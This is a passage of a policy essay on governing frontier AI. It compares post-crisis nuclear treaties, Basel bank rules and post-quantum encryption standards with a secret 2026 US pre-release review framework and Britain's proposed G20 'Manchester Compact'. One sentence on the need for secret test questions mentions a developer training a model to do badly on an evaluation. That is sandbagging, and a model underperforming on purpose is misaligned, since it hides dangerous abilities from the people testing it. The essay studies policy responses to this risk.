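Nuclear power offers an example of binding rules that followed a crisis. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on how countries should report radioactive releases that might cross borders and help each other in an emergency. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties that made much of this guidance binding.

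Those treaties covered warnings and assistance, which cost little. A treaty on the safety of the power stations themselves followed only in 1994, and it left each country to regulate its own stations. A ready draft can shorten a negotiation, but it may not overcome resistance to an expensive rule.

Basel III suggests that an existing agreement can sometimes help negotiators reach a new one, even if it is flawed. The Committee agreed on the first part of Basel III much faster than on Basel I, partly because Basel II, despite its faults, gave negotiators shared definitions and a structure to work with. Pressure from the G20 leaders also sped up the talks.

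The encryption alarm is a more recent but unfinished case. NIST began looking for quantum-resistant encryption in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the vulnerable standards and the ones that should replace them, and includes timelines for federal agencies. NIST announced the report on 27 October 2026, five weeks before the NSA's warning (NIST, 2026).

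Officials who wanted to move faster could therefore tell organisations what to install, which they could not have done if the search for new standards had only just begun. An executive order from June also set deadlines of 2030 for exchanging encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures in the most important systems, and 2035 for the rest. NIST has promised a faster timetable but had not published it by 7 December. The preparation was for quantum computers rather than AI, so a draft can be useful even when it was written for a different danger.

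A rushed change is risky even with a plan. Soghoian warns that replacing encryption in a hurry could cost far more than replacing it on schedule, and could take down important systems.

A draft of AI rules could begin with the parts least likely to go out of date. It could define a serious incident, specify which official must call whom, and give regulators the power to see a company's records after an accident. Governments could practise these steps with simulated incidents and leave the thresholds for dangerous capabilities blank until they had better tests. They could also give any emergency power an expiry date, as Mehta recommends for a reporting system.

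Who drafts the rules also matters, because ministers who need a law within weeks will probably start from whatever detailed plan already exists. Several of the best-known plans for frontier AI come from heads of the companies a law would regulate, including Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. If governments have no draft of their own when a crisis comes, they may adopt one of those.

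## Could AI rules still be made with little public attention?

Specialists could still write a standard for testing AI models without attracting much public attention, because few voters will ever read one. Deciding quietly whether a company may release a famous model is much harder. The American government took on that decision in 2026 and kept its rules secret. Within about a month it faced a lawsuit, and groups that rarely agree had criticised it.

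### Reasons to keep quiet

Publicising AI's strategic importance could make it more dangerous by encouraging countries to race for it. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of risk an attention hazard, where merely drawing attention to a powerful idea makes it more dangerous. For example, in a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

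A politician who wants voters to support strict AI rules may stress how powerful AI is, but military planners abroad hear this too. Fear of losing a race then makes strict rules harder to adopt. According to an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, President Trump pulled a draft order on AI in May 2026, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers want international agreements partly because competition could lead states to neglect safety.

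But governments already know that AI matters, and secrecy can also draw rivals' attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. The attention hazard is a good reason to choose words carefully and protect dangerous technical details, but a weaker reason to hide the rules.

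Specialists may also agree more easily when no politician has to look tough. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, examined nine years of G20 documents and found steady cooperation on AI despite geopolitical tensions. The G20 kept AI apart from great-power rivalry by dealing with it one sector at a time. However, statements that every member must approve will usually sound cooperative, and G20 statements do not oblige any company to act.

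Officials can also move quickly when they use powers they already have. American regulators adopted the 1988 Accord without a new law, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market with a single letter.

### How much attention AI gets now

Frontier AI gets far more attention than bank capital did in the 1980s. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the non-profits relied on California's laws against unfair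 business practices and cited warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, changed his priorities within months. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. On 30 November Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He had talked to Britain's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The speed and nature of a recent cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits had also suggested that the attackers used AI, though the investigation was not finished.

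These events show what employees, campaigners and politicians care about, but not how much AI matters to voters. A poll finding that most people worry about AI would not show this either, because people can worry about AI and still vote on prices or immigration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes growing public distrust of AI, increasingly expressed as anger at data centres. If that is right, voters may care most about the parts of AI they can see near where they live.

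A testing standard could therefore stay obscure even if AI became a major election issue. Even after 2008, few people watched officials in Basel choose the ratios. Voters may demand tests of dangerous models, but they are unlikely to argue about how many questions a tester should hold back for the final score. Such details can decide which models a rule covers, as the different scores for Meta's Llama showed. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that companies would then have the most influence over them.

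Some proposals could not pass without attracting public attention. A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would move all development above 10²³ operations into a single international laboratory and prohibit models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Mehta's hypothetical Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, is at 12 times that limit. The treaty would stop companies from building successors to products that people use every day, so the companies would tell their customers about it.

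### The American framework of 2026

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the NSA decides which models count, based partly on a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

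The 30 days end when a model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines these partners nor limits how long they may have exclusive access to a model. The government and a developer could in principle restrict a model to these partners indefinitely.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used its power to tell an individual company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular export.

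It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. A foreigner who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's code or the numbers it learned in training. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on the model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But American export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer might work out how it was written. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal basis for the letter "novel and uncertain".

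Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, and officials approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. The order's defenders could say that OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products for nearly three weeks.

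Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August and did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models (those that outsiders cannot download) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. People briefed on the framework said it did not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the developer's employees would have only limited access to the model. If that report is accurate, the framework restricts how companies use models internally, which the EU's AI Act hardly covers.

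*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the text under freedom of information law and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records came to 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

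The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to follow. The Next Web reported in August that the framework was not classified, and quoted an official saying this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. In October the government cited the exemption for classified information as one of its legal grounds for withholding the framework. Officials may have classified it in the meantime, or only part of it may be classified.

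### How the framework differs from Basel

Anyone can read a Basel standard, but few people want to. The American framework has the opposite problem.

| | Basel standard | American framework |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the draft | From anyone, normally for 90 days | Known to have come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Final text | Published | Withheld |
| Who or what it covers | Published definitions | Decided by the NSA's director, using a classified test |
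| Legal force | Through each country's law | Voluntary, though officials have used export controls |
| Use by other countries | Any country can adopt it | No country can adopt a text it has not seen |

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported the three companies' feedback and said officials were also talking to many other companies. Even if those talks were thorough, customers and independent researchers could not point out mistakes in the draft. Large banks wrote most of the comment letters to the Basel Committee, but community groups and small banks could at least read the same drafts.

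Publication also helped the 1988 Accord spread outside the Committee. America's allies do not know whether their governments can become trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, that would be a serious problem for Britain, whose institute depends on developers' goodwill to test models before release.

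Secrecy may even weaken the framework at home. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer their models because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn from a detailed account of what a model can do. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts this but sees no reason to hide basic information such as the definition of a covered model. Bank supervision already works similarly, with public capital rules and confidential reports on individual banks.

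### Who gains from informal rules?

Large AI companies may prefer an informal arrangement to a law. The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" argues that these companies can use their access to officials to shape the rules, gain trusted-partner status and keep competitors out. The order tells the government to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

Smaller companies have a similar fear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. It appears not to cover developers of open models, which anyone can download. These developers avoid a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the downloadable Chinese models that worry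 US officials most.

Evidence is mixed on whether the leading companies control the arrangement. They commented on the draft, and the government reportedly cut the review period from a planned 90 days to 30 to win over the industry. But Anthropic is one of those companies, and the government took its models off the market without warning. The greater danger may be that officials can favour one large company over another.

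Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models when the Commerce Department acted. The Transformer commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the department was continuing this feud rather than acting out of serious fear of the models. Officials may well have had a genuine security reason, since Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. But without a published test or threshold, they cannot show that they would have treated another company the same way.

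The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly make his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. The group is critical of Trump, but free-market organisations have also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the arrangement looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to arrange this.

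The framework may still be useful later. The Just Security article that described the abandoned May draft argues that a government test for dangerous hacking ability would be a sound basis for a later compulsory system. Officials would also gain practice in handling unreleased models. But the test would be a sound basis only if it is good, which is hard for outsiders to judge while both the test and the threshold are classified.

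Informal rules are also easy to reverse. The Commerce Department's restriction lasted 19 days, and Trump had earlier revoked Biden's order on AI. To loosen bank capital rules, American regulators first had to publish a proposal, which let Barr calculate its effect. A future president could end the reviews of AI models by no longer asking for them.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has chosen a more public route. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His proposal has four parts:

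- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham has asked for the technical work to start before the political agreement. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami. G20 leaders could use the compact as they used their 2009 promise on bank capital, to give specialists a public mandate without negotiating every test themselves.

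The G20 does not yet have an AI committee that could do that job. The network of testing institutes comes closest, but China and several other G20 countries are not members. The third part of Burnham's proposal would be the hardest to carry out, because independent experts need access to companies' unreleased models and most governments cannot force companies to provide it.

Britain would be asking other countries to accept rules that it has not put into law. It intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may then avoid having to write its law twice. But Burnham has only the institute's expertise to offer other countries, and no threat like the one that persuaded Japan and Germany in 1987.

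Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on a Politico article, lists other obstacles, including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

Others want a wider forum than the G20. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora describe a meeting of 170 countries in Geneva in July 2026. They want independent tests against agreed thresholds before any release, and a fund to help poorer countries take part. They also suggest that a few countries first run joint trials and share the results, as financial regulators do through the Global Financial Innovation Network. Those trials could proceed quietly while the larger group debated the principles in public.

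### Would the United States and China take part?

The United States and China both sit on the Basel Committee and the FSB, and both stayed through years of trade disputes. Bank supervisors reveal little by explaining how they calculate a risk weight, but an accurate test of a model's hacking ability could show a rival what kinds of attack to expect and which weaknesses to fix. The American official who decides which models the 2026 framework covers runs the agency that breaks foreign codes. That agency and Chinese officials would be equally reluctant to share test results with each other.

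China has also begun to treat AI as a strategic export. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. The American letter to Anthropic cut off the kind of remote use that the Chinese draft would allow.

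Either country's controls could obstruct joint testing. American officials might treat a Chinese expert's access to an unreleased American model as an export, and a Chinese company might need permission to run a restricted model on a foreign institute's computers. Encouragingly, the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim of the Chinese draft, and the United States also worries about misuse of its own models.

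American politics is a further obstacle. Trump boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, where India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI. The Deccan Herald reported that the United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of the technology. But a committee like Basel's would not need such control. During its own G20 presidency, the United States also asked the FSB for its AI practices, so it does not object to every international text on AI.

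American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to accept because it didn't require either country to spend money or reveal secrets.

A plan for serious incidents would have similar advantages. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials would need to know whom to call and how to show that the break-in was not deliberate. The two governments could work out a procedure in private, without having to defend their concessions publicly, and then publish it so that companies and hospitals could follow it.

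A rule that delayed the release or training of new models would be much harder to agree on. Each government would want proof that the other's companies were waiting too, and inspectors would have to check data centres that neither side wants the other to enter.
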